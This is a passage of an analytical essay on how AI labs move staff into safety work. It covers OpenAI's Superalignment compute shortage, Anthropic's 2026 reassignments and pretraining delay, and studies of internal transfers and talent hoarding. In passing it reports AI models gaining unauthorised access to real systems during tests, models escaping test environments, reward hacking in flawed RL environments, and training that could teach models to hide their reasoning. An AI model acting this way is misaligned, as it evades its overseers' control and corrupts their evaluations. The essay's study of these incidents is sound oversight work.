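But Sutskever's status is not the only explanation for the team's existence. According to the New Yorker, Altman discussed endowing a prize for alignment work in the spring of 2023 before he came to favour an in-house team. Leike later called the 20% promise "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, the company had a reason of its own to announce an impressive safety team, because doing so could keep worried employees from leaving. Sutskever's name would then have made the promise more credible, whether or not he had the power to enforce it.

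Sutskever's status did much less to secure compute. The most common explanation is the board conflict of November 2023. He sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, voted to fire Altman, and told him the news. He had also assembled memos accusing Altman of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part and left the board.

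Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, although he didn't formally leave until May. Kahn's sources said he played no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving and nobody else on it had enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the conflict. Their account implies that his status had helped the team somewhat before he lost it.

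One of Kahn's sources disagreed, saying the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic supports this view. ChatGPT was a large and growing product, and the chips alignment researchers used could not also serve customers or train the next model. Such a shortage would have affected the team even if Sutskever and Altman had stayed on good terms.

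The team may also not have been ready to use 20% at first. Leike told Filan in 2023 that it still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute wisely, and he told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale. This could explain a small initial budget, but not why managers refused requests for specific projects.

Finally, OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about which safety research was worth funding. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. Because they wrote this after the team had collapsed, their view may have been a justification for the collapse as much as a cause of it.

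The evidence best fits a shortage that existed from the start and grew worse when Sutskever was no longer there to argue for the team. He had only about four months in charge before the board conflict, too little time to show what he might eventually have obtained. Even then, other executives controlled the quarterly budgets the team depended on, and its promised share had no schedule. A written schedule would at least have given Leike something to appeal to after Sutskever was gone.

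## When the company orders staff to move to safety work

OpenAI's Superalignment team grew by recruiting people who wanted to join it. A company can also stop some of its work and move the staff to safety projects, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. The first reassignment began in April and was temporary. The second was still under way when chief executive Dario Amodei described it on 30 November, and it is unclear whether those staff will return to their previous work.

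"Orders" may be too strong a word for some of these moves. Anthropic wrote that it "redirected" its product engineers, which sounds like an instruction, but some may have volunteered. In both cases, the company decided how many people would move, when, and for what purpose.

### The push that began in April

By early April, Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Staff were also running so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls and monitoring no longer sufficed. New infrastructure was being added faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. The team therefore led a company-wide effort to strengthen security, and this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

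About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining or RL into safeguards and security, though Anthropic didn't say how many. The researchers' moves were the closest to a transfer from capabilities to safety, since much of the engineers' new work had little to do with harm from models. Product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime, so the company gave up some commercial progress.

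Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had done so by early summer, after roughly two or three months. With criteria instead of a fixed date, a team can't just wait for the period to end. But people who want their old jobs back have a reason to interpret the criteria generously, so it matters who decides that a team has finished. Anthropic's account of the push doesn't include the criteria or identify who judged whether teams had met them. It is also unclear what happened to the teams that hadn't finished by early summer.

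Most of the results Anthropic listed were changes to infrastructure. The company restricted access to model weights, blocked outbound traffic, and made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where its software runs, and began recording more activity on individual machines so staff could spot unexpected behaviour sooner.

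Anthropic says the push did not cover evaluations adequately, especially those run by outside organisations. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during such tests. The company says its internal security did not contribute, because the models were in a third party's environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. If so, the incidents are not evidence that the hardening failed. They do show that a team can meet all its exit criteria while a serious gap remains in an area the criteria don't cover.

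### The moves announced in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. He argued for slowing AI development enough to make it safe, but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

One step was to move staff. Mathur reported that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

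The 100 employees are in addition to the dozens. Mathur calls them "additional employees", and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei's phrase "over 100 more". If "dozens" means at least 24, the two groups total at least about 125 people, a little over 2% of the company's staff at the end of September. Most of them had not finished moving when Amodei wrote.

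It is harder to tell whether these groups overlap with the people who moved in April. Few of the 150 product engineers can be among the dozens, who came mainly from other teams. But the researchers who left pretraining or RL in April fit the description of the dozens, and Amodei may have counted them again, especially if some never went back. Press accounts also don't say which teams the 100 came from. So adding the April and November figures, for a total of 275 or more, could count some people twice.

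The accounts don't give the numbers going to alignment and to security either. Mathur lists projects in both areas, but the list is a poor guide to how many people work on each. For security, Anthropic was setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing third-party software with its own. For alignment, it was improving its RL environments and pretraining data, and checking whether major algorithmic advances were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. Former RL and pretraining staff would be well suited to the alignment projects because they know how the environments and data were made.

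No return date has been reported for either group, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the moves are temporary reassignments or transfers. If Anthropic intends them to last, it is transferring about six times as many people as Superalignment started with.

| | Push from April 2026 | Moves announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 150 product engineers, plus an unknown number of researchers | Dozens already moved, more than 100 others moving |
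| Earlier work | Product, pretraining or RL | Mainly RL, pretraining and inference for the dozens; unknown for the others |
| New work | Security, reliability and privacy for engineers; safeguards and security for researchers | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| Condition for return | Exit criteria for each team | None reported |
| Work paused or delayed | Most new product features | Pretraining of the next model |

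### The training delay

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph of the essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to give the company time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

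Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may also lose more progress to the delay than it would have a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. But some capabilities work can continue while pretraining is delayed, because staff can still post-train existing models.

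Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was using the six-week delay to move technical employees to safety projects. This is plausible, since pretraining staff are easier to spare when no large run is under way. However, the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes doesn't mention staff, and dozens of people had already moved by the time Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic may have planned the two measures together or adopted them separately for the same reasons.

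Two further restrictions affect what the moved staff can do. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier". During those two weeks, staff may not use the new model for research to make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. A researcher who has moved from RL to alignment could therefore work with the newest model before their former colleagues can use it to improve the next one.

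### Moving staff and moving compute

A lab can move people to safety work without giving them more compute. Superalignment's researchers struggled to get enough for their experiments, and people Anthropic moves to alignment could have the same problem. People it moves to security are less likely to, because rebuilding access controls takes little training compute.

The delay should free a lot of compute at Anthropic for at least six weeks, because the large run that would have used it hasn't begun. Press accounts don't report where this compute is going. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and compute to post-train them. In that case, the moved staff would gain time but perhaps no extra compute.

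Conversely, a lab could raise the share of its compute that goes to safety without moving any engineers, by running more automated tests of its models. The percentage of compute used for safety is therefore not a measure of the percentage of staff working on it, at OpenAI or any other lab.

Other frontier labs have had similar reasons to reassign people. OpenAI, Google and Meta have joined Anthropic since July in reporting that models under testing took actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited, according to Daily Sabah. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down about as much as Anthropic that autumn. But neither a slowdown nor a steady stream of new models shows whether staff changed teams. OpenAI's best-known reassignment, which followed the end of Superalignment, moved people away from safety work.

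### How reassignment compares with a lasting transfer

When a company needs many people at once, reassigning them is much faster than arranging individual transfers. In April, Anthropic's leaders could move whole teams at a time, without the separate approvals that each individual transfer needs. They also paused work on most new features, which might otherwise have required the product engineers to return.

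Learning time matters more in a short reassignment. Suppose a researcher needs six weeks to become useful in a new field. That is half of a 12-week rotation but only about 6% of a two-year transfer. Short rotations therefore suit work that people already partly know. A product engineer who built an internal service can probably make it verify other services' identities without much training. Most newcomers would need longer to learn to design a good alignment experiment.

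AI agents may shorten the time reassigned staff need to learn the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular field. If agents do most of the coding, a reassigned engineer has fewer technical details to learn before starting. But someone still has to decide whether the agents' work is right, which is hard for a newcomer.

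This kind of judgement can be hard, as Anthropic found when it checked its RL environments. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and human reviewers decided which flags were correct. The reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag, which left a flawed environment in training for longer than it should have been. Anthropic didn't say how experienced the reviewers were, but if they were specialists, people on a short rotation would probably do no better.

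A lasting transfer is better for work that never finishes. More detailed records of machine activity are useful only if someone keeps reading them, and misuse classifiers need updating as attackers find ways around them. If the people who built these systems return to product work, the permanent security and safeguards teams have to maintain tools they may not fully understand. An engineer assigned to a single job, such as retiring an old server configuration, can leave when it is done.

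However, people who return to capabilities teams can bring useful safety knowledge with them. An RL researcher who has spent two months on safeguards may notice a flaw in a new training environment that colleagues would miss. Permanent transfers spread this knowledge less widely, because the people who have it stay on the safety team. A lab could use short rotations for fixing specific problems and permanent transfers for monitoring and alignment research.

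Accountability also works differently. After a lasting transfer, the person will probably still be on the safety team when someone finds a fault in their work. Someone on a rotation may have left by then, so the company needs written standards and a permanent team that takes responsibility for the result. The April push had exit criteria, which were something like a written standard, though outsiders can't read them. For November, the only reported test is whether Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. That test determines when pretraining begins, not when staff return. Expecting to return may also affect how independently people judge their old team's work.

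### What the moved staff can take credit for

The moved staff can take the most direct credit for meeting the April exit criteria, because their teams had to meet the criteria before leaving. But the criteria aren't public, so meeting them shows only that most teams did what the company asked.

Reassigned staff can also share the credit for hardening Anthropic's infrastructure. The company says it reassigned people to this effort, and product engineers could plausibly have made many of the changes. But the security team led the work, and Anthropic doesn't say who made which change or how much it could have done without the extra people.

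The repair of the RL environments that spring was mostly separate from the staff transfers. Anthropic credits its environment quality and monitoring teams with rebuilding the system, while the environments' owners made the repairs. These people were doing their existing jobs, or a stricter version of them. Anthropic believes its work against reward hacking that spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to show more dangerous behaviour. Its experiment with deliberately flawed environments supports the view that such repairs matter, but did not test the effect of moving staff.

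Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes another success from the same period. In February 2026, the company set a goal of matching the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty programme to find jailbreaks. The programme pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing its findings with those from bounties run between April and September. Some researchers who rotated into safeguards may have helped, but Anthropic set the goal before the April push, and the announcement doesn't credit them. Better models or a cautious target date could equally explain the early finish.

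The same caution applies to the more than 18,000 internal security issues that Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed. According to Mathur, Amodei described the number as representative of what AI-driven searches for vulnerabilities were finding across the industry. The models may therefore have found many of the issues, though engineers presumably had to check and approve many of the fixes. Without a start date for the count, we also can't tell how much of the work came before or after either group moved.

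It is too early to judge the November moves. More than 100 people were still changing teams when Amodei announced them, and the first visible test will be whether pretraining begins in January. If it does, that could mean that the moved staff worked quickly or that Anthropic lowered its standard. Publishing the standard beforehand would make the result much easier to interpret.

### Critics and the company's reply

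Critics disagree about whether Anthropic gave up much by taking the November measures. One social-media user quoted in a hostile article, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called the announcement "PR alchemy" and accused the company of missing its training schedule and then presenting the delay as moral restraint. Archimedes expressed a milder version of this suspicion in his question about post-training, and asked whether there was any way to know if the delay was "safety-washing".

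Freedom Bunker's own article includes some evidence against the accusation. It reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its stock-market prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights better. If this is accurate, Anthropic gave a security reason for the delay a month before the essay, in a document where a false statement could have legal consequences. The company could still have chosen a convenient time to strengthen its security. According to Freedom Bunker's description, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason in the prospectus, whereas Amodei added alignment in his essay.

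RogerDearnaley took the staff moves as a sign that Anthropic was serious. He argued that the measures went well beyond a delay and that moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety was a sacrifice for the company. He is probably right if capabilities teams lose experienced leaders for a long time, but the sacrifice would be much smaller if those leaders return to a new pretraining run in January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, but this is weak evidence either way because a single day's price can move for many reasons.

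A third commenter, Jacob Young, thought such a public statement would be hard to fake because someone inside the company would expose any attempt to use it as cover for racing ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that the statement is an outright lie, but it does less to rule out exaggeration, because "dozens" and "over 100 more" are vague enough to remain true even if many people return after a few weeks. An employee would have little to expose unless the company had first said how long the moves were meant to last.

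The blogger thezvi raised a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei treats alignment as a matter of operational excellence, where careful people doing their jobs well can make the risk very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most practical problems with today's systems, but wants a much better argument that Anthropic can build more powerful AI safely. If he is right, moving good engineers would do more for security, where the company largely knows what to fix, than for alignment, where researchers may not yet know what would work.

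Anthropic's replies mostly concern the overall pace of its work. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", Freedom Bunker reports. Penn was answering people who ask why Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, but not those who doubt the staff moves. Amodei's main defence is that the delay was a proactive choice. He also says Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing even when that meant a sacrifice, but says that at other times it hasn't, or had no choice.

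The independent evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let in could settle some of this disagreement. Amodei promised them employee-like access, which should allow them to check how many people moved, which teams they joined and whether they were still there several months later. But thezvi writes that the labs have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. Staffing records would reveal far fewer technical secrets than training methods, so Anthropic could share them at relatively little risk.

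## Why labs encourage transfers and why they limit them

A transfer that makes the researcher's current manager miss a deadline next month may still benefit the lab over the course of a year. Whether the move happens depends on how the company, the manager and the researcher each weigh these effects, and on who has to bear the loss.

Labs have explained why they want more safety work, and Anthropic has explained why it reassigned staff in 2026. But no lab seems to have published its reasons for approving or refusing individual requests to move. The best evidence about those reasons is what labs say about safety work in general and how managers behave at other large companies.

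### Reasons labs have given

Safety work can let stalled capabilities work restart. In the summer of 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause it built an automated detector for models that try to escape their test environment. Most RL then resumed, but at the end of August some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better detector. When environments are held up like this, an RL researcher who helps with the reviews may do more for the next model than one who builds another environment.

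The same can apply to releases. The head of a technical safety research group at Anthropic explained the link in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view of what the company needed to do. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company tested how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. If it could not show that its safeguards dealt with the risk, it would pause further releases or the training of more capable models. For the riskiest models, staff would have to write a safety case, a report giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances. If a model is finished before its safety case, the company loses revenue while it waits, which gives it a commercial reason to put more people on safety. This reason is only as strong as the company's willingness to wait, because a lab that would release the model anyway gains no time by adding safety staff.

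Labs also say that safety work has to keep up with capabilities. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly to give prevention time. His argument was about pace rather than staffing, but moving a researcher from RL to alignment slightly slows capabilities work and adds to prevention.

A transfer also affects the smaller group more. Leike told Filan that the community working to make AI more capable was already quite large relative to the alignment community. He was explaining why automating research would help alignment more, but the same reasoning applies to transfers. If one person leaves a group of 200 for a group of 20, the first shrinks by 0.5% and the second grows by 5%.

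Amodei has given recruitment as another reason to take safety seriously. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The chance to move to safety later could attract capabilities researchers in the same way, though the passage doesn't mention transfers. thezvi worries that some candidates cite such practices to seem a good cultural fit, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care.

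Finally, labs have a reason to favor alignment methods that also improve products, as RLHF did for ChatGPT. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a system loses when it is made more aligned. Leike told Filan that a chatbot which was more aligned but seemed much less capable would struggle in the market. He thought a lab could accept a higher tax on a system that did alignment research internally, since that system wouldn't have to attract customers. By this reasoning, a researcher who wants to make a model follow instructions better should find it easier to transfer than one who wants to study a training method that makes models safer but less capable.

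### Reasons observers attribute to labs

Labs have said less about why a colleague might be a better choice than an outsider. The obvious reason is that the colleague already knows the code, the models and the people, and has access to confidential systems. For example, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations in its RL software, where messy code had built up over time. An engineer who had worked in that code would have had a large head start over a new hire, who might have needed weeks just to get access and learn the code.

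A transfer may also keep someone who would otherwise resign. OpenAI announced its promise of compute as a commitment to research, but Leike later described it as a retention tool. Retention is more valuable when a lab wants to keep its findings secret. *The Checklist* points out that important capabilities findings often fit into a few sentences, so people who leave will remember them. If an RL researcher resigns to do alignment work at a rival, the rival may learn something about RL. A lab could therefore have good reason to approve a transfer even if the safety team gains little from it.

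Critics say labs also move people for the sake of appearances, as some said of Anthropic's announcement in November 2026. This is hard to test because labs would publicise the moves whether or not they were sincere.

### Internal movers compared with outside hires

A safety team can usually fill a vacancy by internal transfer or by hiring from outside. In *Paying More to Get Less*, Bidwell (2011) compared these two routes at the US investment-banking arm of a financial company, using its personnel records from 2003 to 2009. The final sample had 5,260 workers, from traders to lawyers and IT staff, who held 7,129 jobs between them. He controlled for rank, type of work, location and other job features to compare people who had reached similar jobs by different routes.

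Workers promoted into a job got better performance ratings than outside hires for about the first two years. The outside hires nevertheless started on about 18% more pay, and they had more experience and education. Their rate of dismissal or redundancy was about 61% higher than that of promoted workers, and their resignation rate was about 21% higher. Bidwell's explanation is that outside hires lack knowledge specific to the company, such as its routines and tools, and that the employer knows less about them when it makes the offer. The two groups' ratings converged over time, as one would expect if the outside hires were learning.

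These figures make internal transfers look better than they are, because they describe promotions, while an RL researcher who joins an alignment team usually moves sideways. Sideways moves accounted for 10% of the job-years in Bidwell's data, against 55% for promotions and 32% for outside hires. To exclude reorganisations, he counted a move only if fewer than 10% of the old unit and fewer than 10% of the new one moved at the same time.

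The people who moved sideways also started with better ratings than outside hires, and they were later promoted faster than anyone else. But before the move, their ratings had been much lower than those of colleagues who stayed, and the bank later dismissed them more often than it dismissed promoted workers. Some had probably moved because they were struggling. Workers who changed unit and rank at once did worse than other internal movers, and often little better than outside hires. The advantage of being an insider seems to be smaller the less familiar the new job is.

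Investment banks and AI labs both depend on well-paid specialists whom competitors want to hire, but the comparison is weaker for skills. An RL engineer who moves to alignment knows the lab's training code but may know little about alignment, while an outside hire from a university alignment group has the opposite strengths. Bidwell's data can't show which matters more. Insiders probably have the greatest advantage in work tied to the lab's own systems, such as monitoring RL runs, and the least in theoretical research.

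Bidwell also didn't count costs that arise before someone starts the job. He told Time (*Why External Hires Get Paid More, and Perform Worse, than Internal Staff*, 2012) that a company that fills jobs internally has to pay for training it could otherwise leave to another employer.

### What a transfer costs the lab

When a researcher transfers, the capabilities team loses their output, which some safety staff also see as a serious drawback. *The Checklist* described staying close to the frontier as perhaps Anthropic's top priority at that stage, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. It argued that a lab loses most of its chance to do useful safety research if it botches a large pretraining run or misses an important new method, because that research depends on access to the most capable models. This was one person's view in 2024, and Amodei has since called for slower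 progress, but a manager can still use it as a respectable safety argument for keeping a good pretraining researcher in pretraining.

Competition strengthens the case for keeping researchers on capabilities teams. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A lab that moves its best RL researchers to safety while its rivals keep theirs on capabilities faces the same pressure on a smaller scale, though the statement does not discuss staffing.

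Some specialists are very hard to replace. Only a few people at a lab may be able to work out why a large training run has gone wrong, and losing one could matter far more than the loss of a single employee usually does. Automating research may not end this shortage soon. *The Checklist* predicts that engineers' time will still limit much of Anthropic's work even after AI systems do a large part of that work, because the company probably won't trust the models with full access to change its code.

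The safety team may also be unable to make good use of the newcomer. It needs an approved post, a manager with time to supervise, and enough compute for another person's experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get enough compute even for its existing members. A lab that wants more transfers therefore has to give the receiving team a larger budget as well as more people. Learning the new work also takes time, both the newcomer's and their colleagues'.

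Doubts about fit or motive can also delay a transfer. The receiving team may wonder whether an applicant cares about safety or just wants to escape a failing project. Bidwell's finding about low earlier ratings suggests that this suspicion is sometimes fair, at least at a bank. thezvi's worry about job candidates applies here too, since an internal applicant also has reason to say what the team wants to hear.

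### Why managers hold on to good people

Even when a transfer would benefit the company, the researcher's current manager may try to prevent it, because the manager loses a productive person and another team gets the benefit. Economists call this talent hoarding, meaning anything a manager does to make a worker less likely to apply for, and get, a job elsewhere in the company.

*Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (Haegele, 2022) examines the practice at a European manufacturer with more than 200,000 employees. Haegele combined personnel records and internal job applications for over 30,000 white-collar and management staff in Germany, mostly from 2015 to 2018, with surveys of workers and managers. Any employee could apply for any internal vacancy through an online portal, so managers had no formal veto.

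Haegele first describes the manager's choice in a simple model. A worker produces *a*, the expected replacement produces *r*, and *c* measures how much hoarding the worker hurts the manager, for example because others might find out. The manager does best by reducing the worker's chance of leaving by (*a* − *r*) / *c*. With invented values of *a* = 10, *r* = 7 and *c* = 10, the reduction is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. A manager has no reason to hold back someone whom an average new hire could replace. The people most likely to be held back are the best performers and those with rare skills, who are probably also the people a safety team would most like to have.

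The surveys suggest that hoarding was common. About 62% of managers responded, and 75% of those said that leaders at least sometimes had to dissuade a team member from exploring jobs in another department. The question was about leaders in general, so the result doesn't show that 75% had done this themselves. 55% acknowledged a conflict of interest in developing their staff, because better-developed workers are more likely to leave the team. Only 36% thought the company valued their effect on workers' careers at least as much as their effect on immediate team performance.

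In a separate survey with over 15,000 responses, 41% of workers said they were afraid to apply for internal jobs because of possible repercussions if their manager found out. A quarter felt they had to ask permission, although the company's rules didn't require it.

Haegele measured the effect of hoarding on applications by looking at 1,359 cases in which a manager moved to another job in the company. A manager who is about to leave no longer has a reason to hold on to workers. In the quarter of the move, the share of the manager's workers who applied for other internal jobs rose by 2.3 percentage points from a baseline of 2.9%, an increase of 78%. The effect was about twice as large in small teams as in large ones, where one departure matters less.

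The extra applicants, who applied only because their manager was leaving, were also unusually good. They had a 49.1% chance of getting a new job, compared with 27.6% for the average applicant. The company had apparently been missing out on people it would have been glad to move.

Haegele found several signs against another possible explanation, that managers and workers were both fleeing a troubled team. Applications didn't rise when a manager tried to leave and failed, and resignations from the company didn't rise when a manager succeeded. She could not rule out every alternative, but hoarding explains the pattern better than the others she tested.

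A manufacturer is a less natural comparison for an AI lab than a bank is. The manufacturer's staff had been there for 13 years on average, while OpenAI roughly tripled in size during French-Owen's year there. AI researchers can also get outside offers more easily, so a researcher whose manager blocks an internal move may resign instead. Published papers should make good researchers harder to hide, and Haegele found slightly less hoarding in fields such as engineering, where patents and other individual achievements are easier to see. OpenAI's managers showed little sign of hoarding when they released two ChatGPT engineers to the Codex team within a day.

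Still, the basic incentive probably exists at labs, where teams have important deadlines and people who are hard to replace, and managers presumably answer for their teams' results. The study is good evidence that such incentives can suppress internal moves, but its percentages should not be read as estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Researchers have their own reasons to hesitate. Someone who changes fields gives up a position as an expert and may have little to show at the next performance review. At the bank Bidwell studied, a sideways move could lead to a quick promotion or to dismissal. A researcher whose request to move is turned down has to keep working for a manager who knows they want to leave. Some will decide it is easier to apply to another lab.

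### A worked example

In this invented example, a capabilities team of ten has eight weeks left before a deadline for a new model. One of its researchers asks to join a safety team, where they would need six weeks to become productive. The capabilities team wouldn't get a replacement. Each researcher produces one unit of value a week for the capabilities team. Once productive in safety, the researcher who moves would be worth 1.5 units a week to the company, because the safety team is more short-staffed.

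| Weeks since the move | Loss to the old team | Gain to the safety team | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 26 | 26 | 30 | +4 |
| 52 | 52 | 69 | +17 |

At the deadline, the mover has been productive for only two weeks, and the company is five units worse off. The company breaks even after 18 weeks and is 17 units ahead after a year. An executive focused on the next release would therefore refuse a transfer that one planning for next year would approve.

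The answer also depends on how much more the researcher is worth in safety. If they are worth the same in both jobs, the company never recovers the value lost during the six weeks of learning. But if unfinished safety work is holding up a release, the researcher might be worth four units a week there, and the company would break even at the eight-week deadline.

The old team's manager sees only the loss of eight units, a tenth of what the team had expected to produce before the deadline. The loss grows over longer periods, so if the manager has to bear it, refusing the transfer is the rational choice over any time frame.

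The company could instead make the safety team compensate the old team, for example by giving it some of its budget. The old manager would then have no reason to object. But if the company judged results at the deadline, the safety team's manager would be giving up eight units to gain three, and would probably turn the researcher down. Over 26 weeks, the same manager would give up 26 units to gain 30, and would accept. If the company absorbs the loss itself by lowering the old team's target, neither manager has a reason to refuse.

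As a compromise, the manager might offer to let the researcher move after the deadline. With the values in the table, the company eventually loses four units from an eight-week delay, because it keeps eight units of capabilities work and postpones 12 units of safety work. But the weeks before a deadline are often worth more than ordinary ones. If each is worth two units to the capabilities team, the delay keeps 16 units and postpones 12, and the manager is right to ask for it. Another deadline may follow this one, so a lab could guard against further delays by fixing the transfer date when it agrees to the first.

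When the managers in Haegele's study were asked what would make them more willing to help people move on, 68% chose easier replacement of the staff they lost, 52% chose more recognition for developing talent, and only 21% chose financial incentives. A lab that wants more transfers might therefore do better to promise managers a replacement than to pay them a bonus. Anthropic's reassignment of product engineers in April 2026 avoided managers' reluctance in another way, because the pause on most new features left those managers with less to deliver.

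## Whether capabilities experience makes safety researchers more influential

One argument for moving people from capabilities to safety is that the lab will listen to them. The argument has four premises: capabilities work teaches people how the lab trains its models, they use that knowledge to make safety proposals that fit the training process, colleagues trust people who have a record of building models, and that trust changes decisions. There is better evidence that the knowledge is useful than that the reputation is.

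### Four kinds of influence

A researcher may influence one kind of decision at a lab but no others. An interpretability team, for example, might get all the compute it asks for but never affect a release.

| Kind of influence | Observable sign | What else could explain the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a method adopted in training | The lab reports a change to its training data, environments or rewards | The change also made the product better |
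| Obtaining staff and compute | The safety team's headcount or share of compute rises | Executives wanted to keep worried employees |
| Changing a release decision | The lab delays, restricts or cancels a model and gives a safety reason | The model wasn't ready |
| Changing what the lab regards as a problem | A new risk appears in the lab's safety framework or routine tests | An incident or outside criticism forced the change |

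Google DeepMind shows two of these signs. Rohin Shah, its head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the company tests models before every launch for present-day harms, such as inciting violence or helping someone write a suicide note. If the results are bad enough, the company doesn't launch the model. A bad result can therefore stop a launch without anyone having to win an argument about it at the time.

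Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the company's Frontier Safety Framework now covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Somebody evidently persuaded colleagues to include it, but Nanda did not say who, or what jobs those people had held before. Evidence about influence inside a lab usually lacks these details.

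### What capabilities work teaches

Someone who has spent two years on RL knows how the lab does RL, but it is less clear whether a safety researcher could learn the same things another way.

Some of the knowledge seems hard to get elsewhere. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a very important skill at a technology company is working in a large codebase written by hundreds of people, which nobody can hold in their head. An engineer has to know when to dig into a fault and when to leave a component alone. He thought this skill was much harder to learn outside that kind of company, though an outstanding researcher could make up for lacking it.

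The second reason Shah gave Wiblin is that Google has to produce a single set of Gemini weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change meant to improve safety can damage several of the others in ways nobody predicted. People who have helped ship a model have seen this happen and probably know better what to check.

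However, few people learn the whole process. A pretraining specialist may know little about the software that serves the model to users. This knowledge also goes out of date. Anthropic rebuilt its RL software in about a month in spring 2026, so an engineer who left the RL team that March would soon have known only the old version.

The useful experience may also be in software engineering generally, rather than in capabilities work. DeepMind's AGI safety team has started a small engineering group to speed up its research. Nanda relayed an appeal from the group's leader, Vikrant Varma, for fast, competent engineers, especially ones already at Google, who could do a lot of good there even if they knew nothing about research or machine learning. Shah said his team's bottleneck had shifted from finding the best approach to getting an obvious one into the product. He wanted people who would "do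 the obvious thing and land it", and a higher ratio of software engineering to machine-learning research.

If the main benefit of capabilities experience is knowing the company's systems, a product or infrastructure engineer could be as useful to DeepMind's safety team as someone from RL. A safety engineer who has worked at DeepMind for years also knows those systems.

### Whether the knowledge leads to better proposals

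The strongest evidence that knowing how models are trained can improve safety comes from Anthropic's RL environments. Anthropic wrote that defective environments, which a model can cheat in or cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

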